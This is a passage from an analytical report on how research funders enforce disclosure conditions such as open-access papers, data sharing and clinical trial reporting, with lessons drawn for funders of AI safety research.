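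Canada allows a rough test of how much discipline affects compliance, because its three main research agencies share one written policy, which requires grantees to make their papers free within 12 months. Winter's *Compliance with Open Access Policy in Canada* reports that about half of the health agency's papers were free to read less than a year after publication, compared with only about a quarter of those from the other two agencies, which fund natural science and engineering, and the social sciences and humanities. Since the policy was roughly the same for all three, discipline accounts for about 25 percentage points. But the Canadian health agency is still some 40 points behind NIH and Wellcome, which also fund health research. Some of that gap would close as waiting periods ended, but discipline can't explain the rest. Larivière and Sugimoto concluded that the funder's arrangements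 mattered more than the culture of the field.

The Canadian health agency asked researchers for links to their papers, but it was unclear what would happen to anyone who didn't provide them. Its repository, PubMed Central Canada, closed in 2018 after collecting only 4% of the studies the agency had funded, so building an archive evidently isn't enough. Compliance also didn't improve by itself as researchers got used to the rule. *Do authors of research funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research* found a smaller share of free papers in 2017 than in 2014, although the drop was no longer significant when the study compared pairs of years. It recommended that the agency try NIH's methods, including withholding money.

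This evidence can't establish how much each factor contributes, because there were only 12 funders and the two with the highest compliance both tied money to compliance, had good archives and funded medical researchers. Researchers' discipline explains some of the gap but clearly not all of it. The changes within NIH and Wellcome in 2012–14 are better evidence of the separate effect of withholding money than any comparison between funders.

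### Who used the papers

In *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention*, Bryan and Ozcan (2021) looked for readers outside universities for the deposited papers by counting citations to scientific papers in the text of patents. They compared NIH-funded papers with other papers, before and after the 2008 requirement. If companies had merely become more interested in science, or if papers had become easier to find everywhere, citations to both groups should have risen.

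They found that the mandate raised free access to NIH-funded articles by 50 percentage points. This roughly matches the rise in NIH's own figures, from 19% to 70% by the end of 2009. After 2008, patents cited NIH-funded research 12% to 27% more often, with no such rise for research that NIH hadn't funded. The comparison would mislead if NIH's research became more useful to industry around then for an unrelated reason. Still, it is much stronger evidence than a count of deposits, because it suggests that outsiders used the information.

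Cambridge Judge Business School's *Clean energy* (2023) describes a similar rise in patent citations after 2014, when the US Department of Energy began requiring its 17 national laboratories to publish their papers without a paywall. This suggests the effect isn't limited to medicine.

Other scientists seem to have gained less. Joseph Staudt compared about a million NIH articles with matched samples and found that the mandate didn't increase the articles' citations. This is probably because most academics could already read the journals through their university libraries. GAO's *Federal Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, made a simpler comparison and found that NIH's publicly accessible papers drew 37% more citations than its paywalled ones, after adjusting for field. But the papers that became free may have been better or more prominent to begin with, and Staudt's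 result suggests that this explains much of the difference.

Disclosure helped people who had lacked the information and did little for those who already had it. A grant condition that makes an AI safety group publish what its close colleagues have already seen in draft may still help a regulator or a journalist, but a funder who asks only the colleagues would conclude that the condition had achieved nothing.

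### Why papers are the easy case, and why they are getting harder

Open access to papers is one of the easiest kinds of disclosure for a funder to enforce. The author has already written the paper for publication, and it normally contains nothing the author wants to hide. Unlike code and logs, it doesn't need to be cleaned up before release. Depositing it took a few keystrokes, and often a publisher or librarian did that.

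Compliance was just as easy to check. Each paper in the archive has a number, and since May 2008 researchers have had to give that number when they cite their NIH-funded work in an application or report, so software can detect when it is missing. Researchers also can't easily comply in name only, because the paper is itself what the condition was meant to release, unlike a folder of unlabelled files.

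Even so, the check covers only papers that NIH can connect to a grant, so a researcher who leaves a noncompliant paper out of a report raises the measured compliance rate. NIH reminds grantees that they must report every paper, including those that break the policy, and Becker Library spot-checks for papers whose authors may have failed to acknowledge their funding.

NIH also had a lot of leverage as the world's largest public funder of medical research. Even with these advantages, a quarter of the papers were still missing four years after deposit became compulsory. An AI safety funder that asks for something more burdensome and checks it less well should expect a lower compliance rate than NIH got.

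Depositing papers has recently become more expensive for many authors. The policy in NIH (2024) ended the 12-month waiting period, which publishers had relied on to sell subscriptions. It took effect on July 1, 2025, half a year early. Almost all the commercial publishers that GAO interviewed said they would now offer federally funded authors only options that carry a charge. Among the 100 journals that publish the most relevant research, the average charge in 2024 was about $3,025 in fully open journals and $4,072 in hybrid ones. GAO estimates that if every publisher had required payment that year, the nine agencies it reviewed would have spent $607–715 million on such charges instead of about $295 million.

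Authors can generally pay publishers' fees from their grants, so part of the cost of the condition returns to the funder and leaves less for research. Shaw (2026), in *Ready to Publish?*, a librarian's advice to medical researchers at Northwestern University, says they can pay, break the policy, or find another journal, though journals that allow free immediate deposit are "relatively uncommon". NIH maintains that nobody has to pay a fee to comply, but *Public Access, Open Access, and the Need for NIH Governance* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, criticizes it for not publicly defending this position against the publishers. In terms of the earlier model, a third party has raised the grantee's cost C from a few minutes' work to several thousand dollars, and the funder has so far not stopped it.

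*Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research* (2026) nevertheless found that papers become free sooner under the stricter rule, but that substantial delays remain.

On December 3, 2026, NIH said it intended to propose that researchers post each paper as a preprint, a public draft, when they submit it to a journal. This may get around the publishers. Marcum (2026), in *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints*, welcomes the plan because NIH has treated preprints as optional for years and he thinks voluntary guidance has failed. He is on the board of a group that promotes preprints, so his support is unsurprising, but his reason matches the history of the archive. The proposal would also bind NIH's own scientists. US law gives their work no copyright, but Marcum has documented that some of their papers still end up behind paywalls.

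## Research data and trial results: why compliance varies so widely

Sharing data or trial results is harder than depositing a paper that is already finished. Somebody has to clean a dataset and explain its columns before a stranger can use it, and a trial may have ended with a result that its researchers would rather not publicize. The share of grantees who made these disclosures ranges from about a quarter to nearly all. The highest rates come mostly from programmes in which staff checked each output while the funder still had something the grantee wanted. But some of those programmes also gave grantees the most help, so it is hard to tell what raised compliance.

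### Data that nobody checked, and data that staff checked

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a council of trustees managed the damages Exxon paid to the public and funded hundreds of research projects. The council expected grantees to make their data public within a year of collecting them, and put this in writing from 1994. It didn't name an archive or say how to share the data.

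From 2012 to 2014 the council paid one full-time and three part-time staff to find out what data remained from the projects it had funded. *A funder-imposed data publication requirement seldom inspired data sharing* (Couture, Blake and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team looked up the grantees, emailed and phoned them, and offered to format their files and write the documentation. The team obtained data from 81 of 315 projects, or 26%. That count is generous because it includes every project that supplied any data, even the 21 whose files came with too little explanation to publish.

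The 26% measures what a team could still obtain between two and twenty-odd years later, so it isn't strictly a compliance rate. Some grantees may have shared their data at the time, and the council gathered data in the mid-1990s but then lost the collection. Still, a dataset that a funded team of four can't obtain isn't public in any useful sense.

Of the 234 projects that yielded no data, only four grantees refused and three asked for money. In 116 cases the grantee replied at least once and then stopped responding, and in 82 the team never reached the grantee. The data from another 17 no longer existed, because somebody had thrown away the files, the technology was obsolete or the grantee had died. Some of the silence may have been polite refusal, but much of it looks like neglect. An archive that took the data in the first year would have prevented a good deal of that neglect.

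Putting the rule in writing doesn't seem to have helped. The team recovered data from 24% of the projects that ended after the written policy, slightly less than overall, and in the statistical analysis a written policy was associated with significantly lower recovery. Couture and colleagues doubt that the wording lowered recovery. They suspect that the first grantees felt a sense of common purpose after the spill, and that the lost collection had at least made them organize their files. Recovery was also much higher in physical oceanography (58%), where instruments often produce files that are ready to share, than in social science (10%), where researchers have to protect the people they studied.

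Aligning Science Across Parkinson's (ASAP), which funds research on the disease, requires grantees to deposit new data, code and laboratory protocols by the time they publish, and it checks every article. Grantees send in a draft, and software lists its datasets, code and materials. Staff then correct the list and tell the grantees what is missing. Thibault, Cobb-Lewis and colleagues, in *A Funder-Led Intervention to Increase the Sharing of Data, Code, Protocols*, compared the first drafts of 102 articles with the versions that journals published in 2024 and early 2025. Grantees had deposited 21% of new datasets at the first draft and 88% by publication. For new code, the share rose from 15% to 72%.

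The increases probably overstate the programme's effect. Thibault and all his co-authors work for the organization that manages ASAP, and their study had no control group. A first draft is also a weak baseline, because many authors would deposit their data shortly before publication anyway, and those who expect the funder to send them a list of omissions have little reason to do it sooner.

The final levels are better evidence. *Investing in Open Science* (Lewis, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), ASAP's own guide for other funders, cites a meta-analysis in which only 2% of medical papers had publicly available data. Estimates for code range from under 0.5% to 34%. Those figures count papers, whereas ASAP's count individual datasets and pieces of code, and researchers who dislike sharing may not apply to ASAP. Even so, these differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and ASAP's 88%.

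ASAP also uses money to encourage compliance. Since 2023 it has paid a journal's publication fee, which averages about $5,000, only when the article complies in full. It considers past compliance when grantees apply again, and it requires each team to use grant money to hire a project manager, who submits the manuscripts and keeps the team's records up to date. Checking compliance takes the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, plus $79,200 a year for software reports on up to 240 articles. A large AI safety funder could easily afford this.

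Even this system has limits. ASAP's staff check that authors have shared their code, but not that anyone else could run it, which Lewis and colleagues say would take too much time and expertise. The folder of unlabelled files from the earlier invented example might therefore pass. Checking also couldn't make grantees meet a deadline that was too short. ASAP at first required them to deposit new mouse strains, cell lines and similar materials with a repository by publication, but they rarely did, because the legal agreements, shipping and quality control can take up to two years. ASAP now asks them only to register the material and begin the process.

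### Reports that the funder publishes itself

The UK's Health Technology Assessment programme funds trials and reviews of treatments for the National Health Service. Each research team agrees in its contract to write a full report for the programme's own journal, and the programme withholds part of the money until the report arrives. Staff also monitor the projects and step in when one has trouble, such as in recruiting patients. The journal publishes nearly every report, whatever the result.

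Turner, Wright and colleagues (2013), in *Publication rate for funded studies from a major UK health research funder*, traced 628 projects whose reports were due by December 2011. The journal had published 582 of them and was about to publish 19 more, or 95.7% in total. The rate was 94% for projects commissioned in 2002 or earlier and 98% for later ones. Projects did even better at submitting their reports, which is what the holdback depends on. Thirteen projects stopped early, and only two of the other 615 failed to submit a report. Both dated from 1993, in the programme's first years, before it had its current procedures.

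The headline figure is weaker evidence about trials, because more than two-thirds of the projects were reviews and assessments of existing research, which are less likely to fail or produce embarrassing results. Of the 201 projects that did primary research, typically trials, 181 (90%) had published or were about to. Turner and colleagues didn't measure how long publication took, and several of them had worked for the programme. But 90% is still high compared with a study they cite of NIH-funded trials, in which a third remained unpublished a median of 51 months after they ended.

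A US funder, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), has a similar arrangement. It sends each final report to outside reviewers and posts a summary on its website whether the findings are positive or negative. PCORI reports in *A Leader in Getting Timely Research Results to the Public* (2021) that 196 of the 224 trials that had finished following their participants had public results, and the other 28 were still under review. For 68% of the trials with public results, those results first appeared on the website. These are the funder's own figures, but anyone can look at the website.

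In both programmes the grantee has to satisfy only the funder, which then informs the public, so it doesn't have to persuade a journal to print a disappointing result. In the earlier model, this lowers the cost C. It also raises p, the chance that the funder notices a failure, almost to certainty, because the funder's own editors are waiting for the report.

### Many funders promised to check their grantees' trials

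Funders' 2017 joint statement at the World Health Organization (WHO) was more specific than its publicity suggested. Each signatory gave itself a year to adopt the promised deadlines for registering trials and reporting results (WHO, 2017). The signatories would work towards having results on a public registry within 12 months of the last measurement of a trial's main outcome, and expected a journal article within about 24 months. They agreed to publish their monitoring findings. They also said that they would consider applicants' record of reporting past trials, and that grants could cover the cost of disclosure.

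*Adoption of World Health Organization Best Practices in Clinical Trial Transparency* (Bruckner, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) scored 21 of Europe's largest medical funders on 11 practices from the statement. In 2021 the funders required or carried out an average of four. Nine monitored whether grantees registered their trials, eight monitored results reporting and six published their monitoring. Only three allowed for any penalty. Most of the 21 had never signed the statement, so the low average isn't mainly due to funders breaking commitments.

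But signing did not guarantee that funders adopted the practices. O'Riordan, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Are European clinical trial funders policies on clinical trial registration and reporting*, looked at 25 funders in Europe and elsewhere, 15 of which had signed. Only the UK's National Institute for Health Research, which runs the HTA programme, had adopted all 11 practices. On average, funders had adopted 49% of them, and 14 funders monitored both registration and results. In the United States, Gamertsfelder, Delgado Figueroa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards transparency*, found that 14 large funders had adopted 37% on average and that two of them published their compliance reports. Philanthropic funders had adopted an average of 2.8 practices, compared with 5.2 for public funders. That is discouraging for AI safety, where philanthropists provide most of the money.

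Volunteers for the campaign group TranspariMED did all three audits, although they let funders correct their scores. The score for the 19 European funders in both of the first two audits rose from 36% to 50% in a year. TranspariMED suggests in *Medical research funders worldwide commit to boosting clinical trial reporting* that its emails to the funders were probably the reason. It also accuses the Gates Foundation, which signed in 2017, of failing to honour its commitments and refusing to discuss the matter.

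The funders' newer statement, the *Joint statement on strengthening clinical trials 2025*, will make such failures harder to see. Its signatories agreed to develop indicators that track funders' progress "as a collective rather than individually", and a collective average wouldn't show which funders had done nothing.

### Researchers register their trials but report late

Some signatories did start checking, and their figures show how much compliance can differ between two duties in the same policy. Wellcome reviewed the trials in grants it had awarded since May 2018. Researchers had registered 124 of the 126 trials that had begun recruiting (98%), but they had registered 30 of the 122 trials that were active or complete (25%) only after the trial had begun. Registering late defeats much of the purpose, which is to fix the plan before anyone has seen data that might tempt them to change it.

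Researchers did much worse at posting results. By September 2023, 56 trials were complete, and researchers had posted results on a registry within 12 months for 14 of them (25%). That figure understates compliance, because 24 of the trials had finished less than a year earlier and weren't yet due. Of the 32 that were due, 20 (63%) were overdue. The groups of 14, 24 and 20 add up to 58, so at least two trials must be in two groups, presumably because their researchers posted early. Wellcome doesn't count a link to a journal article, so the results of some overdue trials may have been public elsewhere.

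The penalty was the same for both duties. Wellcome warns researchers who don't comply and bars them from applying for new grants if they still don't. But registration takes less work than writing up results, and it comes at the start. Journals also expect registration before they will publish a trial, and the law requires it for some trials in the US and the European Union. Wellcome's condition is therefore not the only reason for the 98% registration rate.

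The UK's Medical Research Council provides a closer test of how much threatening current funding improves compliance. From October 2016 it required researchers to use a particular registry, ISRCTN, or for global trials one of several that WHO recognizes as primary registries. MRC (2022), one of the council's audits, found that use of ISRCTN hadn't improved under the policy. For awards from February 2020, the council could suspend a trial's funding until the researchers complied. According to MRC (2025), the use of approved registries then rose from 56% to 98%, or 49 of 50 trials. The council never had to suspend any funding. After several reminders it told three investigators that it was drafting suspension letters, and all three registered. The one trial still not in an approved registry had finished years before the audit, so there was no funding left to suspend.

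The public learned very little from this rise, because researchers had entered all 141 trials in the audit in some public registry, including those from before the threat. Many had used the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which the council doesn't accept, so the threat mainly changed which registry they used. The threat also came with persistent reminders, which might have been enough for the investigators who said they hadn't known about the rule.

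The council made no such threat over reporting results. Of 58 trials that had ended at least two years earlier, 26 (45%) reported results within 12 months and 41 (71%) within the 24 months that the policy allows. MRC's *Review of clinical trials* describes the 24-month rate as "largely unchanged" from earlier audits. Compliance therefore rose sharply only for the duty that carried a penalty.

Researchers may not report trial results even when the law requires it, if nobody enforces the requirement. *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial*, an audit by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covered all 72 NIH trials whose results were due in 2019 or 2020 under both federal law and NIH policy. Researchers submitted results on time for 35 trials and late for 12, and hadn't submitted them for the other 25. NIH had taken little action against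 the researchers who hadn't submitted results, and had continued to fund their new research.

NIH then tightened its checks, according to passages from a 2023 GAO audit reproduced in TranspariMED's *NIH blocks projects of two researchers who fail to make clinical trial*. Since October 2021, grantees haven't been able to submit an annual progress report without proof that they have registered their trials and reported any results due. From July 2022, NIH warned grantees twice before it would consider suspending their funding. NIH officials said that by November 2022 they had brought 235 delinquent grantees into compliance and had never suspended a grant for this reason. One compliance officer monitored all these grants. NIH was stricter with its own scientists, who could now lose their jobs. By December 2022, they had reported results for all 49 of their trials with results due that year,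 two of them after NIH refused to approve new research by the scientists in charge.

These measures may have been better at getting researchers to report overdue results than at getting them to report on time. CenterWatch's *NIH Considers Increased Enforcement as Two-Thirds of Trials Miss Reporting Deadlines* gives NIH figures for 530 trials due in fiscal years 2020 to 2022. Researchers had reported results for 96% of them, but only 37% on time. Late results are far better than none for patients and doctors, but AI moves so fast that a safety result two years late may describe models that nobody uses any more.

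Canada's health research agency, CIHR, reports one of the highest rates, a 99.2% response rate for 2025, in its *Clinical Trial Registration and Results Disclosure Policy* (2026). This is the share of lead investigators who returned a questionnaire (594 of 599), not the share who complied. Of those who returned it, 470 (79%) said they had registered their trial before the first participant's first visit, and most of the others were still setting theirs up. The agency relied on the investigators' own answers. Only 56 trials had finished collecting data on their main outcome, so it is too early to know how many will publish their results.

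The response rate shows that a funder can get nearly all its grantees to tell it something if it asks each one by name, follows up and can withhold new grants. The same agency's archive of papers had stayed almost empty, with no clear penalty for failing to contribute. But a questionnaire is far less work than a dataset, and the answers went to the funder rather than to the public.

### Checking, money and help arrive together

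The rates below have different denominators, so small differences between them mean nothing. The large ones are still informative.

| Programme and duty | Checks | What the grantee could lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez council: publish data within a year | No routine check | Nothing in practice | Data recovered from 81 of 315 projects (26%) |
| ASAP: deposit new datasets by publication | Staff check every draft | Publication fee, standing for new grants | 657 of 744 datasets (88%) |
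| HTA: write a full report for the in-house journal | Staff monitor each project | Part of the current grant | 601 of 628 projects published or about to be (96%) |
| Medical Research Council: use an approved registry | Audits and reminders | Current funding | 49 of 50 trials (98%) |
| Medical Research Council: report results within 24 months | Audits and reminders | No specific penalty | 41 of 58 trials (71%) |
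| Wellcome: post results on a registry within 12 months | Yearly review | Eligibility for new grants | 12 of 32 trials that were due (38%) |
| NIH: submit results on time, 2019–20 | Inadequate | Funding, but NIH rarely acted | 35 of 72 trials (49%) |

Checking seems necessary for a high compliance rate, but not sufficient. Wellcome reviews its trials every year and publishes what it finds, yet most of the results due were missing. One likely reason is that Wellcome puts only future grants at risk, and a researcher may not want those or may expect to get them anyway. The HTA programme holds back money the researcher has already been promised and is counting on. The holdback and the renewal in the first section's invented examples differ in the same way. But the HTA programme also edits and publishes the reports, and its rate includes late ones, so the holdback can't explain the whole gap.

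The best evidence that financial penalties improve compliance comes from the Medical Research Council, because the funder and the duty stayed the same while the penalty changed. But the council combined the threat with reminders, and neither it nor NIH had to stop any grantee's money to get results from the people it chased. We therefore can't tell from the records whether grantees complied because they feared losing money or because they were reminded. A funder that dislikes confrontation might still find it encouraging that no money had to be stopped, as long as its grantees believe it would act.

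Help appears to matter most when it comes early. The Exxon Valdez team offered grantees an archive and free assistance, much as ASAP does, but still failed with three projects out of four because by then people had moved, retired or lost the files. ASAP reaches its authors while the data are still on their computers and they want to publish. ASAP and the HTA programme both gave grantees a great deal of help, which is fair evidence for preferring support to policing, though neither programme relied on help alone.

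The comparison can't show how much each measure contributed to compliance. Funders that care enough to pay for checks usually pay for archives and advisers too, and they may attract grantees who also care. The programmes also differ in field, decade and deadline. Most of the figures come from the funders, and a funder that never checks has no compliance rate to publish, so the record probably makes funders look more effective than they are. None of these programmes ran the experiment that could separate the effects, which would randomly assign some grantees to a holdback and others to reminders or technical help.

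## Complying in form: when disclosures tell outsiders little

The decision model so far gives a grantee two options, disclosing or staying silent. Most grantees have a third, formal compliance, as when the invented group posts unlabelled files for $1,000 instead of spending $30,000 to clean them up. The model therefore also needs c, the cost of formal compliance, and q, the chance that the funder detects it and acts.

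A grantee that complies only in form expects to lose c + q × L, while proper disclosure costs it C − B. It therefore has reason to disclose properly only when

C ≤ c + q × L + B

and when the original condition, C ≤ p × L + B, also holds.

When the funder pays the $100,000 holdback on receiving a link that nobody opens, q is zero, so q × L is also zero, and raising the holdback to $1 million wouldn't change that. If the funder sometimes opened the files, the group would have reason to clean them up once q reached 0.29, or 0.029 with a $1 million holdback.

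A useless disclosure is often not a choice, although the model treats it as one. A grantee may have misunderstood the condition, may not know how to document a dataset for strangers, or may owe its research subjects privacy. Penalties deter only grantees who could comply and choose not to. Clearer wording would help those who misunderstood, and technical assistance would help those who don't know how to document their data, but neither would make it right to publish a patient's records. An outsider who receives nothing usable can seldom tell which reason applies.

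### Data statements have spread much faster than data

A data availability statement is an easy way to pass a check, because it takes only one sentence and an editor or funder can see at a glance whether the paper has one. If the sentence offers the data "on request", nobody tests the offer until a reader asks the author for the data, perhaps years later.

In *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?*, Samuel and Mietchen (2026) used software to find and classify these statements in 6,874,176 biomedical articles published from 2011 to 2025, all from the openly licensed part of PubMed Central. The share with a statement rose from about 2% to 68%, while the share offering data on request rose from almost nothing to 19%.

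Samuel and Mietchen also scored each article from 0 to 10 on what it offered a reader. The main categories were these:

| What the article offers | Base score | Share in 2011 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement naming a repository, with a link or identifier | 8 | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| No statement, but a database's accession number in the text | 6 | 74.1% | 21.3% |
| A statement that the data are open, without saying where | 4 | under 4% | 23.5% |
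| A statement that the data are available on request | 1 | 0.1% | 19.3% |
| Nothing | 0 | 22.5% | 9.6% |

(An accession number is the code a public database assigns to an item such as a gene sequence.) Some categories can earn up to two more points, such as for stating a licence. The average score fell from 4.55 in 2011 to 3.73 in 2025. Samuel and Mietchen attribute the fall to the mix of articles, because weak statements spread faster than strong ones.

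The fall is poor evidence that researchers share less than they used to, because the scoring method causes some of it. An article with an accession number and no statement scores 6. If its authors add a sentence offering the rest of their data on request, it scores 1, although it discloses no less than before. This has probably happened often, because the software found accession numbers in about 75–80% of articles throughout the period. The software also mistook some gene names for accession numbers, so many of the articles that scored 6 in 2011 probably should have scored lower.

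In 2025, 173,474 articles offered data on request, while 94,697 named a repository. Naming a repository doesn't guarantee much, because only 32% of those statements pointed to one in the top class, which typically offers lasting identifiers and long-term preservation. The software couldn't classify the destination for another 48%.

An article that restricts its data to protect patients scores only 2, so a low score isn't always a sign of evasion. Articles with both an ethics statement and a data statement, which mostly report research on people, averaged 3.4, compared with 4.3 for articles with neither.

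Samuel and Mietchen then compared articles from before and after major funders' mandates, and no funder's score clearly improved. On a ten-point scale, scores fell by 0.25 after NIH's 2023 policy, by 0.37 after the US National Science Foundation's 2023 policy, and by 0.58 after the UK Medical Research Council's 2018 policy. They rose by only about 0.01 for Wellcome and for Britain's biology research council.

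This doesn't show that the mandates failed. Scores were falling almost everywhere, and NIH's might have fallen further without its policy. If they would have fallen by 0.5, the policy halved the decline, but if they would have fallen by only 0.1, it may have done harm. Comparing NIH with its own past can't distinguish these cases. That would require similar papers from the same years that the policy didn't cover, as Bryan and Ozcan had for patents. NIH's 2023 policy is also hard to assess because it applied to applications submitted from January 2023. Research takes years, so many of the papers published after that date must have come from grants the policy didn't cover. Samuel and Mietchen warn against reading their comparison as a measure of the mandates' effect.

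*Data Availability Statements of Publications in Journals*, a smaller study, looked at 998 dentistry papers. In journals that didn't require a data availability statement, 10.1% of papers offered data on request and 0.5% linked to a repository. In journals that did, the figures were 79.7% and 6.2%. The requirement was thus associated with about twelve extra offers of data on request for every extra repository link. The two groups of journals may differ in other ways, and these were journals' rules rather than funders', but a funder that asks only for a statement also lets grantees promise data on request instead of linking to it.

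### What happens when someone asks for the data

Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, tested whether researchers who say they will share their data do so when asked. They examined every article that 333 open-access journals from the publisher BioMed Central had published in January 2019, and found 1,792 whose authors had said they were willing to share their data. They requested the data from all of these authors. Only 254 (14%) replied, and 122 (6.8%) sent the data.

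Some of that silence probably reflects how people treat survey emails from strangers. In *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, researchers sent requests to scientists who had published in *PNAS* and the *Nature* journals, and 54% replied. But many replies don't lead to data, as Hussey (2025) found in *Data is not available upon request*. He asked for the data from 52 recent articles that used a particular psychological test, writing to at least two authors of each, and got a reply for 43 articles (83%). Authors agreed to share the data for 22 articles and did so for 14 (27% of the 52).

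In Hussey's sample, authors who promised data on request did not share them more often than authors who made no statement. Authors sent data for 3 of the 18 articles that offered them on request (17%) and for 8 of the 31 that had no statement (26%). The sample is far too small to show that promising makes authors less likely to share. Hussey also knew many of the authors and had criticized research that used the test, which may have discouraged some from sharing. But Gabelica and colleagues also concluded that authors who promised data were no more likely to provide them than authors who hadn't. Hussey cites a review of 13 studies in medicine and health in which between 0% and 37% of requests succeeded.

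*Data sharing statements* (Archer, Barks and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure, but it needs correcting. Its abstract reports that 31% of authors who had offered data on request "ultimately provided access". The researchers had emailed 419 authors to ask whether they were able and willing to share and, if so, when. They didn't ask the authors to prepare or send any data. Of the 137 who replied, 43 said yes and another 49 said they would share under certain conditions. The 43 are 31% of those who replied but only 10% of those asked.

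The replies in these studies help to separate gaming from other causes. The clearest sign of an empty promise in Hussey's correspondence was that an author named as the contact for an article's data had never had the data. Other failures look like neglect or bad luck. Some authors had retired or left academia, and one had recently wiped the laptop that held the data from several studies.

Ethical objections were harder to interpret. Four authors told Hussey that they couldn't share their data for ethical reasons, although their articles said they would. He offered to keep the data private and sign any agreement they wanted. Three of the four then said the data were lost or stopped replying, so ethics probably wasn't their real obstacle. But in Archer's survey, 10 of the 26 authors who refused outright cited ethical or legal restrictions, and for a cardiologist with patients' records, those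 restrictions may well have been real.

Archer and colleagues add that some authors promise data because they fear that an editor will reject a paper that openly declines to share it. If so, the requirement itself leads to false promises. A funder can reduce this by letting grantees withhold something without penalty if they give a specific reason. In the model, grantees then lose little more by refusing honestly than by making an empty promise, and outsiders at least learn that they won't get the data.

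### Registering a plan can change what researchers report

Trial registration offers more encouraging evidence. A researcher who registers a trial names its primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. Without this record, researchers can measure many outcomes and present the most flattering one as if it had been the primary outcome from the start, a practice called outcome switching. If researchers test a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, using the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

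Registration lets readers catch switched outcomes by comparing the paper with the plan, though it doesn't prevent switching. This works only if the researchers registered before they could have seen the data. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 trials in journals on digestive and liver disease. Researchers had never registered 50 of them and had registered another 63 late, so readers had no plan they could rely on for nearly a third of the trials. Wellcome's grantees also registered a quarter of their active or finished trials late.

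Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, suggest that registration can greatly change published results. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

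The best support for crediting registration is that researchers in 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their main result afterwards, researchers could have reported success in about half the trials, which is close to the earlier rate. Kaplan and Irvin also checked rival explanations. Researchers compared the drug with a placebo about equally often in both periods, so the later drugs didn't face harder comparisons. Nearly all the later trials had some industry support, which one would expect to make positive results more common.

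But registration and the date coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. Routine care for heart patients had improved, for example, which leaves a new drug less room to help. Registration also can't have fixed the choice of outcomes from the start in most of the later trials, though it may have done so before anyone saw the results. Kaplan and Irvin list 18 of the 25 as starting before 2000, the year the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened.

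Other fields don't show the same pattern. In *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, a study of acupuncture trials, 58% of trials registered in advance had a significant primary result, compared with 51% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That comparison included only trials whose papers specified a primary outcome, so it may have left out those with the most biased reporting. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment, so it is normal for trials of that size not to show a significant benefit.

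Kaplan and Irvin's result is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. Registration probably constrains researchers most when they expect someone to compare the paper with the plan, which is more likely for an expensive government trial than for a small acupuncture study. Registration would also suit groups that test AI models. A group could register which tests it will run, and what score would count as dangerous, before it sees how the model performs. Quietly dropping an awkward test would then be much harder.

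### NIH replaces its data plans with a form

Since 2023, NIH has required a data management plan from applicants whose research will produce scientific data. Applicants used to write about two pages of prose. For applications due from May 25, 2026, they fill in a form that consists mostly of yes/no questions. It asks whether they will share as much data as is appropriate, whether they will do so by the time they publish, and whether the data will stay available for as long as the repository or journal requires. An applicant who answers no has up to 300 words to explain. The form allows another 100 words for listing the expected types of data and where the data might go.

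According to NIH (2026), its staff had evaluated more than 1,100 of the old plans. Most were acceptable, at least after minor revisions, but many were too long and full of irrelevant detail. NIH wanted to save applicants time and "to aid compliance monitoring". The duty to share data hasn't changed.

Outsiders can learn very little from the new form. Ticking "yes" takes no effort, so a careless applicant and a conscientious one will hand in much the same page. DMP Tool, a service that helps researchers write these plans, welcomes the more structured questions in its post *Evolving Data Management Plans* (2026), but worries that applicants will skip the planning they need to do before they collect data. That is a loss if writing the plan made people think, though Neylon's interviewees disagreed about whether it did. The prose had probably become weak evidence of thought anyway, since language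 models can now write a plausible two-page plan in seconds.

The form could still make checking easier, because NIH can compare it with what grantees do later. Each year, NIH asks grantees whether they have produced and shared data, in which repository and under what identifier. NIAID's *Carrying Out a Data Management and Sharing Plan?*, guidance from NIH's infectious disease institute, adds that grantees who haven't followed their plan must say how they will correct this. A "yes" and the name of a repository are easier to check against an identifier, or the lack of one, than two pages of prose about good intentions.

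However, NIH has loosened some other checks. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026) says that grantees no longer need approval before changing a plan and that, from October 2026, they report the change in their next annual report instead. A grantee can therefore postpone its deadline for sharing and tell NIH afterwards. Individual institutes have also lost their extra requirements, such as the mental health institute's schedule for validating data, according to Becker Medical Library's *Updated Resources for 2026 NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan Format*. The library also reports that NIH's system doesn't yet check the word limits.

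The new form makes box-ticking slightly easier, since the old plans were already easy to pad. It makes checking easier by a larger margin, but only if NIH follows up the identifiers in the annual reports. A tidy format won't be enough. Samuel and Mietchen found that articles whose data statements carried the correct machine-readable tag scored slightly lower for data sharing than articles whose statements had only an ordinary heading. Publishers add the tags and authors write the statements, so good formatting reveals little about the content.

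### Disclosures that are hard to fake

Naming a repository helps because the author no longer controls access, so readers can get the data without having to contact the author. A condition can also require the deposit before the grantee gets something it wants. Hussey cites a study of the journal *Cognition*, which went from encouraging authors to share data to requiring open data at publication. The share of articles with open data rose from 22% to 62%. That is far from universal, even though the journal could have refused to publish the rest, but it is much higher than the share of authors who provide data when they only have to promise to.

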